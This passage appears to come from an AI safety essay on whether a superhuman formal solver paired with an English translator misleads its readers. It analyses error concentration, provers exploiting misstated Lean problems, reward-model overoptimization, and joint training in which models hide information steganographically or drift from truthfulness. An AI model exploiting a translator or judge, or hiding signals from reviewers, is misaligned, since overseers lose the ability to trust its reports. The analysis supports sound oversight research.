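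Some of this strangeness comes only from redundant steps. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that pruning such steps simplified 59 per cent of the proofs longer than one step in a representative training run. Developers could prune the solver's outputs in the same way before translation. Machine proofs are also not always longer than human ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that more than a third of the proofs found by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than the versions in Lean's main library. The paper's author nevertheless suspects that AI-generated proofs are large in an "unnatural" way, and proposes measuring this against the variation within a human-written library.

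All these provers learned from human text or human proofs, which presumably biases their outputs towards familiar forms. A human-blind solver trained from scratch would lack that bias, so its outputs could be considerably stranger.

New concepts may be harder to translate than long proofs. Suppose a solver defines a weighted sum of the stresses at a bridge's joints, with some negative weights, and proves that the sum stays below a limit. English has no word for this quantity, so the translator might call it "the total stress". A reader would conclude that the joints carry little load, even though two large stresses could be cancelling out. Tests on textbook engineering would not reveal the problem, because textbooks use quantities that already have names.

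A translator may cope with all of this. Language models often handle material unlike anything in their training data, and a careful one could write out the weighted sum instead of naming it. But developers cannot tell from the test result whether the translator will cope.

### Features that raise both the score and the error rate

The failure rate can also rise when every solver output resembles something in the test, as in the earlier example of contorted statements. We can use a larger example to ask how strong the link between score and difficulty has to be.

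Suppose 1 per cent of test inputs are exotic, meaning that they rely on unusual definitions or edge cases. The translator gets 5 per cent of these wrong and 0.01 per cent of the rest. The base failure rate is

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 0.06 per cent. Now suppose that 80 per cent of the solver's outputs are exotic. The failure rate on those outputs is

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.04,

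or 4 per cent. The amplification factor is about 67, with no intent on the solver's part.

A test on 1,000 random inputs would contain about ten exotic ones and would have a 55 per cent chance of showing no failures. With 30,000 inputs, the developers could expect about 18 failures, 15 of them exotic. They would probably see the pattern if they looked at what the failures had in common.

The association between score and exoticness need not be extreme to raise the share of exotic outputs from 1 per cent to 80 per cent. Suppose the scores of ordinary outputs follow a bell curve, and those of exotic outputs follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. Exotic outputs then make up about 80 per cent of the top-scoring 1 in 1,800 outputs. If the shift is only one standard deviation, they reach the same share in the top 1 in 1.4 billion. A superhuman search might well be selective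 enough for even a weak association to produce this effect.

In this example, the failure rate would be at most 5 per cent, even if every output were exotic. A criterion that rewards symmetry or simplicity might instead favour ordinary outputs and lower the rate towards 0.01 per cent.

Outputs that score well and outputs that the translator misdescribes may both tend to rely on special conditions. For example, a solver that writes sorting programs and scores them on speed can often gain speed by assuming more about the input, such as that the list has no duplicates or that every number is below a million. If the criterion permits such assumptions, the formal statement lists them and the checker accepts the proof. The translator, however, may leave some of them out. If it omits each assumption independently with a probability of 0.5 per cent, its description will be incomplete 1 per cent of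 the time for a program with two assumptions and 18 per cent of the time for one with forty.

The mathematics of Goodhart's law also changes when errors depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. It models the score as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error, and examines how *G* changes as selection admits only higher values of *M*.

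If *G* and ξ follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, whatever their correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi then construct a case in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small, and the expected goal falls towards zero. With one choice of tail, doubling the selection threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. If the goal and the discrepancy were independent, a heavy-tailed discrepancy would only stop the expected goal from improving beyond some point.

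Mistranslation produces this general kind of dependence. If a mistranslated design is worthless to its reader, the discrepancy equals the design's whole score, however high that is. Whether the bad case applies also depends on the tails and on how often the translator fails among the top scores, but theorems that assume independence can't settle the question in the design's favour.

### Measured error rates

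Few studies have measured informalization by language models, and their methods differ too much to show a trend. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used OpenAI's Codex to translate 38 statements from Isabelle, a formal proof language, into English. Codex translated 29 of them (76 per cent) more or less correctly, compared with 25 per cent when it translated from English into Isabelle.

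Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025) report the most detailed grading in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to describe 1,242 steps from 38 Lean proofs at the level of an undergraduate calculus textbook, and one of them graded every description by hand. In the best setting, where the model filled in templates and had plain-language explanations of the theorems each step used, it made logical or factual errors in 5.15 per cent of steps and left out necessary information in another 1.5 per cent. Without the templates, factual errors were somewhat rarer, but more than 18 per cent of the descriptions left out something necessary. The failure region therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

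Hattrori and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the steps into a complete proof. When the model received all the steps at once, 4 of 17 proofs contained invented reasoning or serious inconsistencies. None did when the model summarized each part of the proof separately and then combined the summaries. The researchers attribute the difference to the size of the input.

That is the closest thing to direct evidence that longer inputs cause more errors in informalization, but it is weak. Even if both methods were equally prone to failure, all four failures would come from the same method one time in eight. The staged result also weakens the earlier calculation about long proofs. With about 33 steps per proof and an error rate of 5 per cent per step, a typical proof would have had one or two wrong steps, yet the final texts showed no serious deviation. Most of the step-level errors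 seem to have been harmless or to have disappeared in the summaries.

Newer systems do much better on familiar material. Experts judged roughly 1,155 steps for Guo and colleagues and found informalization at fault in only four, or about 0.35 per cent. In three of those four, the translation into Lean was also wrong. The informalizer had instructions written specifically for the course, and most steps were short statements of standard linear algebra.

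The same informalizer did worse on Lean's error messages. Experts found that 61 of 97 messages about individual steps correctly identified what was wrong. For incomplete proofs, only 3 of 13 messages based on Lean's raw output did so, compared with 11 of 13 hints based on lemmas the researchers had prepared for the course. A faithful rendering of an unhelpful message also counted as a failure, so these figures don't measure mistranslation alone. Still, they suggest that a translator's results on prepared material are a poor guide to how it will handle raw machine output.

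*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn logical formulas back into English, and its human evaluation found minimal errors. The paper warns that errors remain possible, particularly for complex expressions, but doesn't measure how the error rate changes with complexity.

Error rates measured on older models can be much higher than those of current ones. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) studied translation from prose into Lean statements, with GPT-5.2 as a judge. The judge accepted 21 per cent of GPT-5.2's own single attempts and 83 per cent of the statements from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review classified only 4 of the 54 rejections for the two newer models as real translation errors, so their true error rate is probably much lower than 17 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewing models, although the researchers had validated the review procedure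 against human judgments. If informalization, the reverse task, has improved as much, a current translator's errors on ordinary inputs may be very rare.

Accounts of machine-found proofs rewritten for people are encouraging but contain no error rates. Erdős Problem 728 concerns when certain products of factorials divide one another. Harmonic's Aristotle system proved it in Lean, based on an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how that proof became a readable paper. Another mathematician first ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof. Sothanaphan then worked through many drafts with ChatGPT, which supplied much of the wording. He rewrote parts himself and checked everything by hand.

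At one point the prose differs from the Lean code: it uses a counting lemma directly, while the code uses a consequence of that lemma. Sothanaphan notes the difference in a remark, and it is harmless. He doesn't say how many errors he corrected, which would have been the most useful number for judging an unsupervised translator. There is no such number for AxiomProver's proof of Fel's conjecture either, because Chen and colleagues wrote the readable version without AI.

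No published study seems to measure how a frontier translator's error rate varies with the length, depth or novelty of a formal input, or to test whether a solver's highest-scoring outputs are harder to translate than its ordinary ones. The evidence supports the claim that errors cluster, at least in older or smaller models, but whether strong searches lead to those clusters is still a matter of argument.

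### What kind of errors these would be

Without feedback, a solver can make mistranslations more frequent but can't control their content. In the worked example, 1,000 reports would contain about 40 material errors instead of fewer than one. The search is not biased towards errors that persuade the reader to build a dangerous bridge rather than errors that lead the reader to reject a safe one. The harm per error should be about the same as for an honest translator struggling with difficult material.

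The errors may still be biased because of how language models write. Omitting a condition from a general claim makes the claim stronger, so a translator that tends to drop conditions will overstate results. A translator that tends to write familiar statements will produce errors that look reasonable. Both tendencies come from the translator's training and would exist with a weak solver too.

Readers may also be worse at catching these errors than existing studies suggest. Students agreed with the experts on 83 per cent of the steps that Guo and colleagues' system had misrepresented. But the students had written those steps and could compare the system's version with what they meant, which someone reading about a superhuman solver's design cannot do.

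High scores can also make the same translation error more harmful, because people are more likely to act on a report of a bridge that uses half the usual steel than on a report of an ordinary one. If the best designs are also the hardest to describe, the translator will fail most often on the reports that people most want to use.

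## Evidence from theorem provers given misstated problems

Mathematicians have accidentally run an experiment that resembles pairing a strong solver with a fallible translator. They give a theorem prover a collection of open problems written in Lean and keep the proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. Some of the formal statements differ in meaning from the original problems, an error known as a *misformalization*. The prover can't alter a statement and gets no extra reward for settling a faulty one, but faulty statements tend to be overrepresented among those it settles because they are often easier.

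Problem 58 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green shows how much easier a misstated problem can be to settle. Green asks whether two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, must contain a pair of numbers, one from each set, whose sum is composite. His question implicitly concerns large *N*. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an early Lean version that covered every *N* from 1 upwards. When *N* = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. A prover could therefore refute the Lean version in a few lines without addressing Green's question.

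Misstating an open problem probably often makes it easier. A problem that has stayed open for decades has no easy proof and no easy counterexample, or somebody would have found one. Nobody has attempted the misstated version, so it may well have an easy proof or counterexample. Provers can usually submit a proof or a disproof, so they succeed whether the slip makes the statement trivially true or trivially false.

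### How ease becomes concentration

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 formal statements, of which 2 per cent are misstated. A prover settles 60 per cent of the misstated statements and 1 per cent of the faithful ones, so it succeeds on 120 of the 200 misstated statements and 98 of the 9,800 faithful ones. Misstated statements then make up about 55 per cent of its successes, an amplification factor of about 27, although the prover has no information about which statements are misstated.

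The factor equals the success rate on misstated problems (60 per cent) divided by the overall success rate (2.18 per cent). It can't exceed 1 divided by the overall rate, the limit given earlier for a checker that only accepts or rejects.

If the faithful problems are harder and the prover settles only 0.1 per cent of them, misstated problems make up 92 per cent of its successes and the factor rises to 46. If the prover improves until it settles 30 per cent of the faithful problems, the share falls to 4 per cent and the factor to 2. On a fixed set of problems, better provers therefore reduce the share of successes that come from misstated problems, but that share can rise again when people move on to harder problems.

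### What provers find in Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind and outside mathematicians maintain the repository that Firsching and colleagues describe. It holds 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved problems. The rest are mostly small tests of definitions. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations, which Firsching and colleagues sort into three levels. At the *translation* level, the source is clear and correct but the Lean version departs from it. At the *underspecified* level, the source is correct but omits a detail. At the *source* level, the original text doesn't express what its author intended.

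| Level | Type | Corrected | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3.1% | A misplaced bracket changes which quantity equals infinity |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | 35.4% | "All coefficients are odd" includes the zeros above a polynomial's highest term |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48.1% | The Lean version lacks a hypothesis that the source states |
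| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | 7.9% | Green's problem 58 covers small *N* |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | 5.2% | A later paper drops "at most" from Erdős problem 918 |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% | Erdős problem 728 has no upper limit on a gap |

Translation errors account for 87 per cent of the corrections. In the one about odd coefficients, a small slip makes the theorem vacuous. The definition requires every coefficient to be odd, but every polynomial has zero coefficients above its highest term, and zero is even. No polynomial satisfies the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials is automatically true.

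Reviewers who know Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution. The maintainers also run automated provers across the repository to look for proofs and disproofs. One is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to prove Lean theorems. According to Firsching and colleagues, inspecting the results by hand "primarily reveals misformalizations". They give no figure, but "primarily" suggests that most of the results worth inspecting come from faulty statements, even though human experts had already reviewed the collection.

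AlphaProof exposed one such fault in a draft of Erdős problem 918, from an online catalogue of more than a thousand problems by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The problem asks whether an infinite graph can need far more than countably many colours to give neighbouring points different colours, while every subgraph of the smallest uncountable size needs at most countably many. The draft left out "at most" and required each subgraph to need exactly a countable infinity of colours.

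No graph can meet that requirement. If countably many colours are enough for an uncountable subgraph, then uncountably many of its points share a colour. No two of those points are neighbours, so they form a subgraph that needs only one colour. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, and a 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal confirms that "at most" was intended.

Problem 978 was misstated in the informal text, before it was formalized. It asks whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. For a cubic, *k* − 2 is 1, so the value must have no prime factors. Only 1 and −1 qualify, and a cubic takes each of them at most three times, so the answer is trivially no. The answer is also no if a single prime's (*k* − 2)th power divides every value of the polynomial. Firsching and colleagues credit several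 attempts to formalize the problem, not a prover, with leading to a corrected version. That version requires *k* to be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and rules out polynomials with such a common divisor. A prover could still have answered the original question by giving one cubic as a counterexample.

A prover's success on a misstated problem doesn't always depend on the error. The Lean version of problem 124 contained an unintended extra hypothesis that could have made it easier. The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave it to the prover Aristotle, whose proof didn't use the hypothesis. Anyone can confirm that a proof doesn't need such a hypothesis by deleting it and running the kernel again. Counting the misstated problems among a prover's successes can therefore overstate how many of those successes depend on an error.

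Problem 728 falls between these cases. The question is how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. One formal version only required *a* and *b* to be larger than a fixed fraction of *n*, and the gap *a* + *b* − *n* to exceed a multiple of log *n*. Setting *a* and *b* equal to *n* satisfies this version whenever the fraction is below 1 and *n* is large, because the two products are then identical and the gap is *n*. The corrected version also sets an upper limit on the gap.

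Sothanaphan describes how Aristotle, an AI system, proved one reading of an Erdős problem that was then vaguely worded. Kevin Barreto announced the proof on 4 January 2026. Participants in an online forum decided that it was only a partial result and settled on the reading they thought Erdős had meant. Two days later Aristotle proved that version too. Lean could certify both proofs, but people had to decide which reading of the problem was the intended one.

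### Counts from systematic runs

The published runs give precise numbers of attempts and successes, but much less information about the successes that reviewers rejected.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which language models write Lean proofs, learn from the compiler's error messages and can call AlphaProof for individual steps. The system attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the repository and solved nine. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

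For two of those nine, problems 125 and 741(i), AlphaProof Nexus first proved an unintended version. Both problems originally referred to "density", which was formalized as *natural density*, the limit, as *N* grows, of the proportion of numbers up to *N* that belong to a set. That limit may not exist, so a prover might answer a question about it just by showing that the proportion does not converge. After the proofs appeared, the wording was changed to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in problem 741(i), both of which always exist. AlphaProof Nexus solved the corrected versions as well.

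The system had more trouble with problem 57 on Green's list, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. It solved the easier version, for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system couldn't immediately prove that version. A numerical search suggested a counterexample, the researchers wrote it up as a formal problem, and the system proved that it worked.

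The same team used Google's Gemini to formalize 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Before attempting a conjecture, the prover had to show that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. It found proofs for 44 conjectures that a manual review judged to be correctly formalized and previously unproven. This figure covers only proofs that passed the review, so it doesn't show how many failed.

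In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) interprets the result differently, as a review of all 44 successes that found no misformalizations. If that's right, the rule of three puts the misstated share of such successes below about 7 per cent, which would be evidence against strong concentration on this collection. The conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, which are relatively easy to formalize, and most have probably received little attention. Faithful statements may therefore be about as easy to solve as faulty ones.

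Adamczewski then gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models with a simple set of tools. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per statement. Adamczewski did not validate the statements further, and he thinks that some are probably misstated and that those are probably easier to settle. When he rechecked the 147 proofs with comparator, it did not confirm the submissions for five conjectures (about 3 per cent), whose formalizations had what he calls an unusual defect. Such a defect does not necessarily change a conjecture's meaning.

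A newer system, h1, showed the pattern more clearly when Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran it on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures. It settled eight and exposed several misformalizations, often through short disproofs. In one case, it disproved the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns when a space must be a sphere, because that version lacked a hypothesis. Dropping the requirement that the space be compact, for example, would make ordinary three-dimensional space a counterexample.

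If "several" means three to eight, misstated problems made up 27 to 50 per cent of everything h1 settled. Moalla and colleagues consider finding these errors as important as finding the new proofs, and the maintainers have since fixed most of the errors.

| Run | Attempted | Settled | Misstated problems among the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 353 | 9 | At least two earlier proofs of unintended versions |
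| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 492 | 44 | None among the 44 that passed review |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS (Adamczewski) | 492 | 147 | Unknown; five statements had a defect |
| h1, open targets (Moalla and colleagues) | 236 | 8 | Several, in addition to the eight |

The maximum possible concentration also differs between these runs. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 per cent of its statements, so its amplification factor couldn't have exceeded 3.3. AlphaProof Nexus settled 2.5 per cent of the Erdős statements, so its factor could have been as high as 39. The OEIS results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when almost all the problems are too hard for the solver.

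Feng and colleagues used a Gemini-based system to survey hundreds of Erdős problems. This was a different kind of test because the system wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey drew scrutiny over whether the system had proved its claims or merely retrieved them.

### How many statements were wrong to begin with

Calculating an amplification factor requires a base rate of errors, which is uncertain here. Dividing 291 corrections by 7,559 statements gives about 4 per cent, but this counts only the errors that people have found, some of them because a prover's success drew attention to a statement. Errors in problems that no prover has settled are more likely to go unnoticed, which makes the base rate look too low and the factor too high.

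Firsching and colleagues also report an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from those not listed as open. It found 14 unfaithful statements, which they describe as a lower bound. If misstated problems make up half of a prover's successes, they are overrepresented by a factor of 13 when the base rate is 4 per cent, but only 3.6 when it is 14 per cent. The audit didn't cover open conjectures, whose error rate could be higher or lower.

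It also showed that most errors don't make a problem easier. Seven of the 14 faulty statements were still valid problems and at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three were weaker than intended. If a prover settled 60 per cent of those three and 1 per cent of everything else, it would settle about 2.8 statements out of 100 on average, and 69 per cent of its successes would be on misstated problems. The amplification factor would be about 5 for misstatements in general but about 22 for the three easy ones. The overall factor depends on how common these easier misstatements are, because the prover's successes are concentrated among them.

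### From misstated problems to misdescribed outputs

These results concern translation into formal language, whereas the solver's outputs need translation out of it. A misstatement can make a problem easier to settle, but a mistake in describing a finished design can't raise the design's score. Description errors would therefore concentrate in high-scoring designs only if score were linked to how hard a design is to describe. The prover results show that a search can concentrate on errors without any information about them, but their amplification factors don't carry over to a translator that describes outputs.

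The evidence applies much more directly if the translator also turns people's requests into formal problems. Suppose someone asks for the lightest bridge that can carry a certain load, and the translator leaves out the bridge's own weight. This makes the formal problem easier, and the solver may find a very light design that the checker accepts. If the solver fails on most faithfully translated requests, a large share of its successes could come from requests where the translator left out a requirement.

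People wrote the early statements in Formal Conjectures by hand, while most recent contributors have used AI tools. Gemini wrote all 492 OEIS statements. People and language models may make different mistakes, so the shares in the taxonomy are a poor guide to the mistakes of a particular translator. But the selection effect requires only that some errors make problems easier, whoever makes them.

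Most of these provers are also language models, and what they learned from mathematical writing could lead them towards the intended problem or help them notice a loophole. Aristotle's proof of problem 124 is consistent with the first possibility. A human-blind solver would not know what the person meant and would treat the loophole as part of the problem. The arithmetic would still apply, since it depends only on how often the solver succeeds on each kind of statement.

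These errors were also unusually easy for reviewers to catch. A disproof of the Poincaré conjecture is so surprising that any mathematician would check the statement, which is short and can be compared with a published original. People who expect a superhuman solver to succeed will be less suspicious when it does, and they may have no original to compare its output with.

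## How feedback could teach a human-blind solver about its translator

Without feedback, a solver may produce outputs that the translator misdescribes, but only by chance. If feedback gives misdescribed outputs more reward than correctly described ones, training will make the solver produce more of them, even if it has no concept of a translator or a reader.

Suppose a solver designs bridges that are safe only below a certain wind speed. It can state this condition as a hypothesis of its theorem or include it in the theorem's definition of an "admissible load". Both forms get the same formal score. The translator omits the condition from its report 0.5 per cent of the time when it is a hypothesis and 20 per cent of the time when it is in the definition. Readers approve 60 per cent of the reports that mention the wind limit and 80 per cent of those that don't, because a bridge without restrictions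 sounds better.

Without feedback, nothing pushes the solver toward the form that the translator gets wrong. Four kinds of feedback could do so, and they differ in how much information reaches the solver and how often.

### Training the solver and the translator together

The strongest channel is joint training, in which developers adjust both systems at every step to raise a shared score. That score might combine readers' approval of the English report with a test of whether another model can recover the formal output from it. The solver receives at least the score each time, and possibly a gradient, which specifies how to change each of its parameters to raise the score. The translator changes too, so its omission rate can rise above 20 per cent. The pair could learn to leave the wind limit out of the report, which pleases readers, and to signal it through an odd phrase so that the other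 model can still recover it.

Image networks have done something similar. CycleGAN is a method for converting images from one set into another, such as photographs into maps, and back again. Its networks train together to produce realistic images from which the original can still be recovered. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN did both by hiding information about the original in a nearly imperceptible high-frequency signal. A workshop version with the same title (Chu and Zhmoginov, 2017) connects this to sets of images that have no natural one-to-one mapping between them. Formal designs and English reports have no such mapping either, since a readable report leaves out most of a bridge's specification.

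The closest successor that uses text is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers use to study what happens inside language models. A writer model describes an activation (a list of numbers from inside a language model) in English. A reader model then tries to reconstruct the numbers from the English alone. The two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this objective requires the English to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

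They keep the text readable by first training both models on summaries that Claude wrote and by adding a KL penalty. In their tests, the descriptions became more informative during training, but many details were false. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the writer may name a king who isn't in the passage.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with false initial examples. The experimenters first trained one pair of models on Claude's best guesses about what a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, was representing, and another pair on nonsense that Claude had written to be false. They then trained both pairs to reconstruct activations. Claude Opus 4.8 judged what share of the writers' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text Qwen had been reading.

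| Initial examples | Variance in activations explained after training | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible, the pair that started from falsehoods communicated almost as well as the pair that started from sensible guesses. Even the latter became less truthful as it got better at reconstruction.

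Joint training did remove text that carried no information. In another run, the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial example. The writer dropped it within 100 training steps, presumably because descriptions had a length limit and the sentence took space. A false statement can survive joint training if it varies with the activation in a way the reader can decode.

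This doesn't prove that the models invented a hidden code. Most descriptions correctly quoted the last word of the text, and a pair trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which covers that word, still explained 67 per cent of the variance, so the false statements may have contributed little. The experiment also used a small model and a small dataset. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, although its reconstructions were less accurate. In that version, 64 per cent of claims about themes and 24 per cent of claims about details were judged plausible.

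In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several measures of usefulness over twelve training runs. All improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the period in which a book was written and the technique behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Developers who watched only the shared score would not notice this decline. Other measures, such as revealing a secret word that a model had learned to withhold, improved for most of the training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information useful to people with information that helps reconstruction more.

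In all these experiments, the model under study stayed fixed, and only the writer and the reader adapted. A solver in joint training could also change what is being described, so the experiments may understate the problem.

Developers can get some of the benefits of joint training while information flows in only one direction. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a solver to answer school mathematics problems and then froze it. They trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model could check them. The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and the combined system answered 56.9 per cent of the test problems correctly, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver alone. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable answered only 22.3 per cent correctly.

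The comparison may exaggerate the advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model might have scored lower because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. Their measure of faithfulness covers only the final answer, so a translator could change the reasoning and still get full marks. They also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow. Their training relied on known correct answers, which developers wouldn't have for a superhuman solver's hardest problems. Still, the solver was frozen, so it could not learn anything about its translator.

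### Rewarding the solver for its translated text

Developers might instead keep the translator fixed and reward the solver based on ratings of the English report, given by people or by a model trained to predict people's ratings. The solver then receives one number per attempt, which contains much less information than a gradient, but training can involve very many attempts.

In the bridge example, designs win approval 60.1 per cent of the time when they state the wind limit as a hypothesis and 64 per cent when they put it in the definition. With about 1,200 verdicts on each form, the difference is twice its standard error. Reinforcement learning would then tend to shift the solver towards the definition, and the rate of omissions would rise from 0.5 per cent towards 20 per cent. The solver would have learned only that putting conditions inside definitions earns more reward, and its parameters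 would contain no model of human psychology.

If readers compared each report with the formal statement and rejected every omission, their feedback would instead favor the hypothesis form. But people use a translator because they can't easily make that comparison, especially for outputs beyond human ability.

A language model could act as the judge, but that creates its own problems. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a language model judged true and penalized those it judged false. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, presumably because a vague statement gives a judge little to mark as false. Using the judge only for a final 50 steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. Their reward trained the model that writes the descriptions, but a solver under similar pressure could produce outputs that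 tend to receive vague descriptions.

### How far a learned judge can take the pressure

The standard experiment on this kind of pressure comes from OpenAI's 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The researchers replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and had it compare pairs of answers. They used 100,000 of these comparisons, holding back a tenth for validation, to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

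The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-*n* selection, the change in the gold score followed

gain = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

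Under this formula, the gain peaks when *d* is α/2β and returns to zero when *d* is α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. If the best result came from choosing among 54 candidates, choosing among about 440,000 would erase the entire gain. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, on which the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. These multiples are extrapolations, but they suggest that a solver that searches far more than its developers tested could lose everything the feedback had gained.

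Larger proxies and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence. The gold scores of optimized models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

That last result is mildly reassuring because it suggests a more capable solver doesn't automatically exploit a judge more at the same distance from its starting point. But people want a superhuman solver because it can move much further from that point. The experiment also had no translator, and with one, the proxy's mistakes would include approving reports that misdescribe their designs.

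### When the score rises and the true value doesn't

The gold score in the 2022 experiment would not have fallen if the proxy's errors had been independent of quality and followed a bell curve. The errors may have been *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the error grows.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a solver can exploit such errors while barely changing its behaviour. Suppose that the original solver's reward exceeds any large number *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and that errors cause the extreme rewards. A new solver behaves identically, except that one output in 1,000 earns more than 10,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10. Because so few outputs change, the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats and the average true value barely moves.

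The solver can reduce the KL divergence even further by relying on rarer outputs with higher rewards. If one output in 100,000 gets a reward above a million, the average reward rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. A KL penalty therefore can't prevent this, however strict it is.

The same strategy requires a large KL divergence when the tail is light. If the chance of exceeding *t* were *e*^−*t*, the one-in-1,000 strategy would require about 10 nats, and the smallest divergence that could raise the average by 10 would be 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar contrast between light and heavy tails for a solver that keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. When the error is independent of value and has a much heavier tail, a very high reward almost always comes from a huge error. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the selected outputs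 falls back to the average without selection.

Mistranslation could produce such errors if readers score designs by the benefits the reports claim. For example, reporting newtons as meganewtons makes a beam sound a million times stronger than it is. A yes-or-no verdict has a maximum of 1, which rules out the extreme case. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards for this reason. A bounded reward can still favour the wrong outputs, as in the bridge example.

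They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards for extremely improbable strings. A language model that produced the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the errors were light-tailed too. The reward models are from 2024 or earlier, and neither was used to score translations of formal outputs.

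Heavy-tailed errors can also make a good correlation misleading. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rule of thumb for such errors when they are independent of the goal. By this rule, a measure that correlates at 0.99 with the goal can become counterproductive when someone selects more strictly than the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of about 0.99995. Readers' ratings of a superhuman solver's reports are unlikely to correlate that well with the designs' real value, and a strong search selects far more strictly than the top 1 per cent.

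### Letting readers choose among several answers

Developers could leave the solver's training unchanged and have the solver offer several designs. The translator describes each design, and a reader picks a favourite. Choosing one description out of eight conveys three bits of information, but the solver learns nothing from the choice unless somebody sends it back.

The reader's choice can favour errors anyway. If the solver uses both ways of stating the wind limit equally often, about 10 per cent of its reports omit the limit. A reader who sees four reports and always prefers a bridge with no wind limit will choose a faulty report 35 per cent of the time. The optimization pressure comes from the reader's choice, and the solver learns nothing new about people.

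The same thing can happen with a single design. Suppose the translator describes it eight times and the reader picks the clearest version. If 1 per cent of descriptions leave out a condition, and readers find those the clearest, then 7.7 per cent of the chosen descriptions will leave out a condition.

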